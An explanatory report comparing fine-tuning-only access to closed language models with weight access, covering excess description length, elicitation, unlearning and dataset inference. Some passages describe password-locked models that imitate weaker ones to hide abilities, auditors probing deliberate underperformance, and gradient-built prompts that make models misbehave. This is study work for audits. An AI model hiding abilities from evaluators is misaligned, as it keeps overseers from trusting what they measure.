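# What fine-tuning access can and cannot show about a language model's internals, compared with weight access

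## What each kind of access lets a researcher see and change

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets through training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers, and outsiders can usually only send text to these closed models and read the output.

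A few companies sell a level of access between querying a model and having its weights. Their customers can fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, and then query the result, but the company keeps the weights. The services are meant for businesses that want a model to follow a house style or a fixed format. Researchers have used them to study how fast a closed model picks up a new behavior, how far the behavior spreads beyond the training examples and how the model describes itself afterwards, and have used the results to argue about what the model represents internally. In this report, fine-tuning-only access means this arrangement, and weight access means having the model's parameters. How far fine-tuning-only access can substitute for weight access depends first on what a fine-tuning service provides.

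### An experiment run through a service

Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, has a general habit of telling users what they want to hear. She writes 300 short dialogues. In each, a user mentions being conservative or liberal and asks about tax policy, and the assistant gives an answer that fits the user's politics. She plans to fine-tune the model on these dialogues and then check whether it also flatters users on a topic the dialogues don't cover, such as their poems.

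OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps. She saves the dialogues in a text file, one per line, each with the user's message and the answer she wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. She then uploads the file, names the base model and starts a job. For ordinary training on example answers, she can set three numbers, whose ranges appear in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*: the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data (1 to 50); the batch size, or number of examples behind each update of the weights (1 to 256); and a learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of each update (any positive number). OpenAI picks any values she doesn't set. For some models she could also choose a different method, such as reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grading program scores the model's own answers and training favors those with high scores.

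The researcher then waits for the fine-tuning job to finish. In OpenAI's worked example, which used ten questions about the weather in American cities and ten epochs of training, the job covered 1,700 tokens and took about 15 minutes. When the job finishes, she receives a record of the settings, the random seed, the token count and the name of a new model, which she can query like any other.

The researcher also gets loss figures, which measure how badly the model predicts the answers in the data. In standard training, loss is the average of −log *p* over all tokens in those answers, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1. Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of the same OpenAI models, and its guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, lists a training loss for each batch, a validation loss at the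 end of each epoch, and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Researchers have used such curves as evidence of what a model could already do. OpenAI keeps a checkpoint, a full copy of the model that she can query, for each of the last three epochs. If a job runs for ten epochs, she can't query the model as it was after the first unless she pays for a second, shorter job.

Much of what happened in between is hidden from her, including the optimizer, which is the rule that converts errors into weight changes, and the actual learning rate. Microsoft explains that the multiplier applies to the rate the developer used in the original training, and OpenAI has not published that rate for GPT-4.1. A multiplier of 0.1 may therefore produce small weight changes in one model and large ones in another.

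OpenAI's guide also does not specify which weights the training changed. Microsoft says it uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The 16 is the rank of the addition, and it limits how complicated a change the training can make. A customer cannot set the rank or choose which matrices to train. If the model fails to learn something, she cannot easily tell whether the cause was the model itself or an addition that was too small.

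The researcher also can't be sure which data the model was trained on. A provider could drop some of her dialogues, or add its own examples to keep the model polite or safe, and the job record has no field that would reveal either change. Providers also check the results, as Microsoft does when it runs safety evaluations before releasing the checkpoint of a paused job. Suppose the model she trained to flatter users about taxes is blunt about poetry. Flattery about taxes may be unrelated to flattery about poems, or the provider's own examples may have kept the flattery from spreading. She can't tell from her records which explanation is right, and the same ambiguity applies when researchers fail to reproduce open-model results through a service.

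### What weight access adds

A researcher with the weights on her own machine can choose the optimizer, the rank and the data, and can save a copy of the model after every step. She can also inspect the model's internal activations while it runs.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation, a vector of some thousands of numbers, for each token. A researcher can look in activations for information that the model has extracted from the text but has not (yet) put into words. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A typical probe computes a weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b* from an activation *h* and outputs yes or no according to its sign. If a probe can classify sentences as true or false from activations alone, then the activations carry some information that correlates with truth. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient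 for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which such tools found evidence that language models represent space and time, and that networks sometimes represent something like truth along a single direction.

To use a probe, a researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder relaxes this requirement by learning a large set of directions *d* from the model's activations. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … while keeping nearly all the coefficients *f* at zero. The few directions with nonzero coefficients for a given token are its features, and a researcher can try to work out what each one stands for by reading the texts in which its coefficient is nonzero.

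Weight access also gives researchers gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change with a tiny change in any weight, activation or input. Researchers can use gradients for search as well as training. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that use them to build prompts that look like gibberish to a person but make a model misbehave. They doubt that queries or human guesswork would find such prompts.

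The researcher can also intervene, changing an activation *h* in the middle of the computation and observing the effect on the output. She can add a steering vector, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv* for some fixed direction *v* and strength *α*. She can also copy in an activation from a run on a different prompt, or delete one component. Interventions are the main evidence for a circuit, a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behavior.

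Finally, a researcher with weight access can subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after, which gives the exact change that training made. This is a form of model diffing, which compares two related models through their weights or their activations on the same text. A customer of a fine-tuning service causes such a change but can't compute it, because both sets of weights stay on the provider's servers.

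Weight access also shows a researcher more of a model's output, including the probability of any word the researcher picks. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher would check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its top choice is some third word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has supplied these probabilities since two early ones, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1.

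### Behavioral, representational and mechanistic claims

Arguments about access go wrong most easily when people confuse one kind of claim with another. Casper and colleagues' example of flattery illustrates this well. They imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal.

A behavioral claim describes what the model does, for example that it answers the same question about taxes differently for self-described conservatives and self-described liberals. Anyone who can query the model can test this by sending the question a few hundred times with each self-description and comparing the answers.

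A representational claim is about what information the model holds, such as whether its activations carry the user's political leaning while it computes an answer. Testing it requires a probe or a similar tool. Casper and colleagues observe that a failed probe would be very informative here. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the activations, the model would not have the information it needs to pander, and this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed transcripts. This is right in principle, but a failed probe rules out only the kinds of encoding it could have detected. The probe will also almost certainly succeed in this case, because a model that can answer "what did I say my politics were?" must carry the information somewhere. The experiment becomes more interesting when the user only hints at their politics.

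A mechanistic claim is about which internal process produces the behavior. For example, the middle layers might infer the user's political leaning, and later layers might use the result to choose the slant of the answer. A successful probe does not establish such a claim, because the activations can contain information that the model does not use. The natural test is to replace the part of the activation that encodes "conservative" with the part that encodes "liberal", keep the prompt the same, and check whether the slant of the answer flips.

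Suppose that in the fine-tuning experiment, the model does gush over bad poems after training on the tax dialogues. That is a behavioral fact about the trained model. The researcher would like to conclude that GPT-4.1 already contained a single general representation of pleasing the user, which is a representational claim about the weights before training. To support it, she needs at least two more premises. The first is that the training drew on something already present instead of building something new. The second is that a shared representation is a better explanation for the spread of flattery than the alternatives, such as the model having many separate habits of flattery that the data strengthened all at once. Most of the disagreement over fine-tuning as evidence about internals is about whether anyone can support such premises without looking inside the model.

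### Arguments over how much access is enough

Most of the published debate about access concerns audits, in which outsiders examine an AI system for risks. When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models relied, as far as the public knew, on queries and some documentation. Their first argument against relying on queries is that an auditor can test only a finite number of prompts. One harmful answer proves that the model can give harmful answers, but an auditor who gets none in 10,000 attempts needs a further assumption to conclude anything about other prompts. An account of the model's internal computation could cover whole classes of inputs at once.

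They add that a researcher who can only query a system cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also patch the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, since the reasons models give tend not to match the reasoning that produced the answers.

These are persuasive criticisms of query access, but the argument for weight access is weaker. Casper and colleagues grant that interpretability methods are imperfect, and that the thorough analyses they cite covered simple tasks and had not yet been scaled up. Weight access makes strong assurances possible in principle but does not guarantee them.

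In their scheme, fine-tuning is a white-box technique, like reading activations and computing gradients, because it requires someone to change the weights. But they describe it as a way to uncover dormant abilities, for example by training the model a little and checking whether it will now explain how to commit a crime. This is a behavioral test of a modified model, so the "white-box" label doesn't imply that the person who ordered the training has seen the model's internals.

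Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put fine-tuning access between queries and weights, which seems the better place for it. Their paper defends query access as the minimum that every auditor should have, so it can look like a reply to Casper and colleagues. It argues that the training data, the training procedure, and the architecture without its weights are each compatible with many models that behave differently, so only access to the trained model yields evidence about the system that people will actually use. Queries are the least intrusive way to get that evidence, and the same test works on a system of any design. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. In that comparison, weight access would let the auditor inspect every part as well.

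Cen and Alur say that the necessary minimum of access is insufficient in some contexts, but they disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much more to ask for. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor an audit to every system. To decide how much access a given audit needs, they treat it as a hypothesis test. Let *f* be the system, a function from inputs to outputs (or distributions over outputs), and let *g* be a function that scores it, so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies, and asks what evidence would justify rejecting it. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries under a New York City law on bias in automated hiring tools, which concerns the rates at which a tool selects different groups.

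This framework suits behavioral claims very well, but it cannot express the other two kinds. The function *f* only maps inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same score on every possible *g*, and no number of queries could tell them apart, however different they are inside.

Fine-tuning can sometimes distinguish networks that compute the same function, which is the best reason to take it seriously as evidence about internals. For example, one toy network might compute *f*(*x*) = *wx* with *w* = 2, and another *f*(*x*) = *abx* with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Both double their input, so queries cannot distinguish them. If each is trained on the same example with one small step of gradient descent, the slope of the first changes by some small amount *δ*. In the second, both weights move, and the slope changes by (*a*² + *b*²)*δ*, or 5*δ*, to first order. The networks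 now behave differently because the way a network learns depends on its weights as well as the function they compute. But a network with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 would also have changed by 5*δ*, so this measurement rules out the single-weight network but cannot distinguish the two networks with two weights.

Michaelov and colleagues, who consider scientific research rather than audits, are the most critical of closed models. They find them generally unsuitable for evaluating a model, comparing models or explaining behavior, for three reasons. First, versions change or disappear. They cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Second, a whole product answers the query, with hidden instructions, filters and perhaps several models, so outsiders cannot attribute the behavior to the language model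 itself. Third, researchers lack information about closed models. Behavioral work on explaining a closed model would be sound "only in principle", if someone solved all three problems. They consider closed models unsuitable for mechanistic work. Even open weights are only sometimes enough for it, since questions about where a behavior came from may also require the training data or code.

They define a closed model as a system that takes in text and gives out text, and they do not treat fine-tuning services as a separate level of access. Of their three criteria, such a service does fairly well on versions, since a customer trains a dated snapshot and, according to Microsoft, should get the same result from the same seed and settings, with rare exceptions. This holds only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot. The service adds little information beyond the loss figures. It also makes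 credit assignment harder, because the training process is hidden as well as the product, and an odd result may come from either.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is no reason to choose a closed model, because the claim that only closed models have the most advanced abilities itself needs evidence that holds up despite the three problems. This is fair for benchmark scores, but it is less useful to a researcher whose question is about GPT-4.1 in particular, or about a behavior that no open-weight model has yet shown. Michaelov and colleagues answer the complaint that open-weight models are expensive and hard to run by arguing that convenience does not make an inference valid. They also point to cheap hosting and to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility that lets researchers read the internal states of open-weight models on shared machines.

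The same arrangement could work for closed models. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that would let an auditor run any white-box analysis while the developer keeps the parameters, and they mention OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a narrow existing example. Outsiders therefore lack access to a closed model's activations partly because providers choose not to offer it. Michaelov and colleagues are not aware of any closed model whose provider supplies its internal states.

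One important use of a closed model is as an existence proof. If a researcher trains GPT-4o on one narrow kind of data and it then misbehaves broadly, she has shown that this can happen to a commercial model, even though some details are hidden from her. The objections to using closed models apply when she tries to explain why it happened.

### The closing of OpenAI's service

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023, for GPT-3.5. It later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service. OpenAI is now shutting it down in stages. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

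Eight days later, on January 14, OpenAI retires GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions, and every model fine-tuned from them. Researchers who trained one of these models will keep their data and transcripts but lose the model itself. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, but researchers would have to negotiate this with its sales team. Many of the published fine-tuning experiments on closed models used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so most outsiders will be unable to repeat them or query the resulting models.

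Microsoft is a temporary exception. Its schedule as of June 2026 listed training of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for existing customers until at least April 2027, and use of the resulting models until October 2027. The last day to become a GPT-4o fine-tuning customer was March 31, 2026, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on Microsoft's blog. A laboratory that already had an account can still rerun an old experiment there, but on a different company's training system, which may differ in ways the laboratory can't see.

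Other providers still offer fine-tuning of newer closed models. Since May 2026 Microsoft has offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 under gated access. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, with checkpoints, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud also has a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models. Researchers can therefore still run experiments with fine-tuning access alone, but an experiment on Gemini 3.8 Flash does not repeat the one on GPT-4o. If the results differ, the cause could be the model, the training method or the provider's filters, and after October 2027 probably nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft will be able to return to GPT-4o to check.

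## What the speed of learning shows about prior ability

The researcher's conclusion in the flattery experiment depended on fine-tuning having drawn on something GPT-4.1 already had. The usual evidence for this is how quickly a model learns. Suppose a model fails a test of multiplying two-digit numbers, but passes it after training on five worked products. There are 8,100 such products, so five are unlikely to have taught the model to multiply. More likely, it could already multiply, and the examples got it to do so when asked.

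Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already had, which is called elicitation, or give it a new one, which is called teaching. The difference matters for safety because someone with a handful of examples can elicit a dangerous ability, while teaching one usually takes much more data. Test scores alone do not distinguish the two, because a model that has the ability but does not show it and a model that lacks it can both score zero before training and score well afterwards. The course of training may still differ, and a customer of a fine-tuning service can observe part of it.

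### Learning measured in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this intuition as excess description length (EDL), which a researcher can compute from a training log. EDL is based on the fact that loss is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a correct answer, and both have a copy of the same model. She can shorten the message on average by using short codes for answers the model assigns a high probability and long codes for the rest. The most efficient code takes −log₂ *p* bits for an answer with probability *p*, which is the model's loss on that answer, calculated with base-2 logarithms. An answer with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 0.87 takes about 0.2.

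Suppose Alice has 100 questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first answer, and both train their copies of the model on it in exactly the same way. The copies stay identical, so she can encode the second answer with the updated model, and so on through the list. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without receiving any weights. The total number of bits she sends is the sum of the losses on each example, measured just before the model trains on it.

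Some of those bits did nothing to improve the model, because even the fully trained model can't predict every answer with certainty. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that remains at the end:

EDL = Σ (*ℓᵢ* − *L*)

The sum runs over the examples in the first pass through the data. *ℓᵢ* is the loss on example *i* before the model trains on it, and *L* is the final model's average loss on test examples from the same source. Any later epochs affect only *L*, since Bob already has the answers.

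Suppose the loss starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.2 over 100 training examples. If it drops all at once after five examples, Alice sends 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 bits. Sending 100 new answers with the final model would take 20 bits, so EDL is 29 − 20 = 9 bits. If the loss instead falls evenly over all 100 examples, it averages 1.1 bits, so Alice sends 110 bits and EDL is 90. Both models end with the same performance, but the second learned ten times as much information from the data.

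Nine bits can be enough to select a skill the model already has, though they may seem too few to produce a new one. Suppose a model's predictions are split evenly among eight interpretations of a task, each giving a different answer to the first question. The model's loss on the first example is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and that example rules out seven interpretations. If the model can already carry out the eighth, it gets every later answer right, however complicated the skill is.

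Inferring prior ability from a small EDL is less secure, because some tasks are easy to learn. A model can learn to end every message with the word "over" from a few examples, but we wouldn't call this a latent skill. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, *C*(*T*), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, and *C*(*T* | *θ*) as the length of the shortest such program that may also use a model's weights *θ*. The difference, *C*(*T*) − *C*(*T* | *θ*), is the information the model holds about the task. Fast learning suggests that *C*(*T* | *θ*) is small, but this is evidence of prior ability only if *C*(*T*) is large.

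Nobody can compute either term exactly, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider the first hard even to estimate. An untrained network offers a rough substitute. They used a range of methods to adapt the open-weight model Olmo3-7B to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The best result was 67.6% correct from the trained weights and 1.1% from random weights, so school math is clearly not easy in the way that ending a message with "over" is.

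### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

EDL measures how much a model takes from its training data. A cruder method bounds that amount by limiting how much the model can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of the recovered ability was probably already in the parameters that training didn't change.

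Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using a variant of LoRA that trains a small set of numbers controlling how strongly the model's weight matrices act along their existing dominant directions. Training 13 of these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions instead gave only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

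The number of parameters a model needs therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on written solutions makes the model learn wording that is irrelevant to getting the answer right, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant. Qwen may also have seen similar problems during its original training, so some of the elicited ability may be memory of them. In a separate comparison, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model at 88% on GSM8K, using another group's evaluation. If prompting and scoring can change the result by 12 points, some of the 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may have come from adjusting to the test.

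*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) is the main experimental test of EDL. Donoway and colleagues report testing Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, EDL per token fell steadily as the researchers added training examples, because later examples added little information. When the model had to learn the ability from scratch, EDL per token rose at first. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level of performance.

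These patterns would prove little if the researchers had only guessed which abilities the models had. In their causal control, they took a task that a model had to learn from scratch and first taught the model the underlying skill in another form, in one case multiplication written with operators. Learning the target task then looked like elicitation and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is the strongest evidence for the inference from speed, because the researchers gave the model the prior ability themselves. When they shuffled the answers among the questions in a second control, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when the data contain no pattern that generalizes.

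*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations without the password was often enough to restore an ability completely. Training on one locked ability also released others, including some behind different passwords, so it must have weakened the models' general tendency to hide abilities as well as restoring one skill.

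Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, then built models with hidden abilities that were harder to release. For multiple-choice questions, good prompts still worked, but steering vectors did not. For writing code, only fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability. Steering requires weight access, so an outsider with a fine-tuning service could have found an ability that a common white-box tool did not reveal. Auditors also use fine-tuning to test models that may be underperforming deliberately. But the abilities in these experiments were hidden by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning may bring them out more easily than it would a naturally hidden ability.

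### When speed misleads

Learning the format of an answer is easy to mistake for a latent ability. Suppose each training answer has ten tokens, of which nine are a fixed phrase and the last is the result of a calculation. Before training, each token of the phrase has a loss of 2 bits and the result has a loss of 6, for a total of 24. After five examples, the model predicts the phrase perfectly, and the total falls by three quarters to 6 bits. But the model has not learned arithmetic or shown that it could already do it. To avoid this mistake, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

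The amount of data can also make EDL misleading. In another of their toy models, a task consists of *K* separate facts, each example reveals one at random, and knowing a fact saves *Δ* bits whenever it comes up. This is pure teaching, but EDL is still small after only a few examples, because most test questions concern facts the model hasn't seen and the final loss stays high. For 50 facts worth 4 bits each, their formula gives about 0.35 bits per example after 10 examples, 1.2 after 90, and 0.4 after 500. A researcher would therefore get nearly the same figure at 10 examples, when the model has learned few of the facts, as at 500, when it has learned nearly all of them. She needs to measure at several dataset sizes to see the rise and fall, and to check that the final model can do the task.

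EDL is also an average over the test data. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of questions, the average improvement is only 0.03 bits per question. A low EDL in that case means the rule is rarely useful on the test, and isn't evidence of whether the model knew the rule before fine-tuning.

Slow learning is weak evidence that an ability was absent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits of added data, parameters and code to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score on GSM8K. After the developer had also trained the model to follow instructions and solve problems, additions beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and later training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it. The developer's later training had included problems from GSM8K's own training set, which could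 explain part of that reduction. Even so, the pretrained model was far ahead of one with random weights, so needing a large amount of information did not mean it was starting from nothing.

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL also depends on the training procedure. Suppose the learning rate in the worked example were ten times lower, so that the drop came after 50 examples instead of five. EDL would then be 50 × 1.8 = 90 bits, the same as for the model that learned gradually over all 100, even though the original model was the same. The toy networks in the previous section also learned at different speeds, despite giving identical answers before training. Such a difference may come from how a model's weights are arranged rather than from how much it knows.

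### What a fine-tuning service lets a customer calculate

A customer can estimate EDL if the service reports the loss on each training batch and a validation loss at the end. She multiplies each batch's loss in the first epoch by the number of answer tokens in that batch, adds up the results, and subtracts the final validation loss multiplied by the total number of those tokens. Services usually report loss in natural logarithms, so she divides the result by 0.693 to get bits. The validation examples must come from the same source as the training examples and must not overlap with them.

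A small batch size gives a finer measurement. With ten examples in a batch, the model doesn't change until it has processed all ten, so the smallest EDL she could measure in the worked example is 18 bits, even though the true figure could be 9 or less. Because the service reports only an average over all the tokens, she can also train on bare answers to keep format out of the calculation.

A researcher with only fine-tuning access can run the same task with different amounts of data and with shuffled answers, which covers two of the checks in *Bits That Count*. She can teach a related skill first only if the provider lets her further train a model she has already fine-tuned. She can't train ten chosen parameters, start from random weights or calculate EDL per trainable parameter, because the provider controls the size of the addition to the weights and often conceals it.

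That last quantity matters if a model fails to learn. According to Donoway and colleagues, small adapters such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, or about 1 bit per trainable parameter in teaching. They consider the reason for these thresholds an open question. For the 131,000 added parameters described earlier, the thresholds would be roughly 1,300 to 13,000 bits for elicitation and 131,000 bits for teaching.

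Hidden training settings are most likely to mislead in comparisons between closed models. Suppose GPT-4.1 learns a chemistry task from 20 examples and another company's model needs 200. The first may have known more chemistry, or its provider may have used a higher learning rate or a larger adapter. Researchers with weight access take care to control for such settings. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates, the highest 2,000 times the lowest, and kept the best one for each number of trained parameters. The AI company Thinking Machines also searched for the best learning rate in every condition when it compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret*. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) instead set the rate so that one step moved the weights equally far with two types of adapter.

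A customer can imitate the search by trying several values of the learning-rate multiplier on each model, but she pays for every run and the other hidden differences remain. She can't measure how far the weights move, so she can't equalize that distance across the models. Comparing two tasks on the same model with the same settings, or one task before and after an intervention, is safer.

EDL applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far. Donoway and colleagues note that reinforcement learning needs a separate treatment, so a customer with access only to reinforcement fine-tuning has no established way to calculate it.

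### Relearning facts that developers tried to remove

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. If the model relearns the facts quickly afterwards, they may never have been removed. Deeb and Roger (2024) pointed out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this test has no reliable baseline. When a model recovers its accuracy after 50 training steps, nobody knows how many steps it would have needed if the facts had been removed.

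*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* retrained a model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others. The facts had to be independent, so that learning one didn't help the model guess another. One dataset, for example, contained 20th-century events and their years, and learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't tell a model when some other event took place. The paper applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on four fifths of the facts and asked multiple-choice questions about the rest. The model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged its other knowledge. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

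The test clearly improves on counting steps because it needs no assumption about how fast a model without prior knowledge would learn. It also found information that probes, which require weight access, can miss. Deeb and Roger mention RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on dangerous topics. Simple probes on these activations do not reach high accuracy, but people can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts. A probe detects only what the model computes on a given input, so it may miss facts that are stored in the weights but not retrieved for that input.

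Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reported that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance a model lost under two unlearning methods. Such data could hardly have retaught the facts. Prompts with five examples, or simple rewordings of the question, could also raise accuracy more than tenfold, so fine-tuning was sometimes unnecessary.

A customer of a service could run either test on a closed model, because both depend only on answers before and after training. She would need to know which facts the developer had targeted, and the provider would have to accept her data. If the facts did not come back, she could not conclude that they were gone, because some unlearning methods are designed to make fine-tuning harder, and a small adapter or a low learning rate could have the same effect. Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts planted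 by an extra round of fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining, so testing an unlearning method on planted facts can make it look better than it is.

### Recognizing a model's training data

Researchers have also used a model's response to fine-tuning to test whether a particular dataset was in its original training data, which matters in copyright disputes. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a test called CatShift in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*. They cut each document in half, fine-tune the model to produce the second half from the first, and measure how much this changes its completions of other documents from the same dataset. They then repeat the procedure with documents the model can't have seen and test statistically whether the two sets of changes differ.

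They tested this on open-weight models trained on the Pile, a public collection with 22 parts, so they knew which documents had been in the training data. For the model Pythia-410M, a dataset from the training data scored higher than one from outside it about 98% of the time. With a fixed cutoff, the method identified 15 of the 22 training datasets and did not wrongly flag any others. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service with its default settings, at an estimated cost of $156 per dataset. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.00006 for books thought to be in its training data, compared with 0.71 for books thought not to be.

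Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed a model's completions more for familiar text than for unfamiliar text, which is surprising if one expects the model to have little to learn from familiar text. They suggest that memorized text lies in regions where the loss is very sensitive to the weights, so even small updates have large effects on the output. A customer who sees her model's answers change sharply after fine-tuning therefore cannot conclude that it has absorbed much new information.

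The evidence for closed models is much weaker than for open ones. With the Pile, the familiar and unfamiliar documents were random splits of the same collection, but the two groups of books used for GPT-3.5 may differ in age or style as well as familiarity. The statistical test responds to any difference in how the completions changed. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that text overlapping with other training data is hard to classify and settings such as the learning rate can affect the result. Comparing with unseen documents helps with hidden settings, because the same service trains the model on both. But a dataset owner still has to find unseen documents that resemble her own in every other respect.

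### Where the ability was and why the model did not show it

Suppose the model that learned two-digit multiplication from five examples could already multiply beforehand. It might have had a general procedure or memorized all 8,100 products, and either could lead to the same sudden drop in loss and an EDL of 9 bits. Donoway and colleagues state that models with similar EDL may have very different internal representations. They also leave open how the information from fine-tuning is distributed across a model's layers. A researcher with the weights can begin to study that by comparing the layers before and after training, but the loss curve reflects only their combined effect.

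The reason for the earlier failures is equally uncertain. A model not trained as an assistant might have continued the test by writing more questions instead of answering the ones it was given. Another might have answered correctly in words when the grader accepted only digits, and a password-locked model might have been imitating a weaker one. Five examples could fix any of these problems. An auditor would be much more worried about the password-locked model than about the other two, but the speed of learning would not distinguish it from them.

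## What generalization after fine-tuning shows about learned concepts

How far a behavior spreads after training is separate evidence from how fast the model learned it. If GPT-4.1 praises bad poems after training on the tax dialogues, the researcher has to work out which concept connects the two topics. "Tell users what they want to hear" would explain the praise, but so would "be positive about everything". She could distinguish them by testing the model on a user who hates his own poem. The model would agree that the poem is bad if it had learned the first concept, and praise it if it had learned the second.

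The general method is to fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples, ask it questions far outside that set, and look for a concept that would explain the answers. If the answers draw on knowledge missing from the fine-tuning data, the model must already have had it, and fine-tuning only connected it to something new.

### Naming a hidden city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service on the distances and compass directions between coded places and known cities. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, though no training example identified it as Paris, and four other codes stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers trained ten models, each for one pass through about 5,000 examples per code. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right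 name 56% of the time on average.

This is out-of-context reasoning, which means using information spread over the training data to answer questions that did not appear in training, without that data in the prompt. No single example was enough to identify the city. A distance from Sydney puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance is needed to tell which point is correct. This requires knowing where the reference cities are and which city lies at the resulting point. The models also used knowledge about Paris unrelated to distances. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with foods from neighboring countries as the wrong answers, they gave the correct food a probability of 57% on average. The fine-tuning data did not mention food, so GPT-3.5 must have learned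 this earlier.

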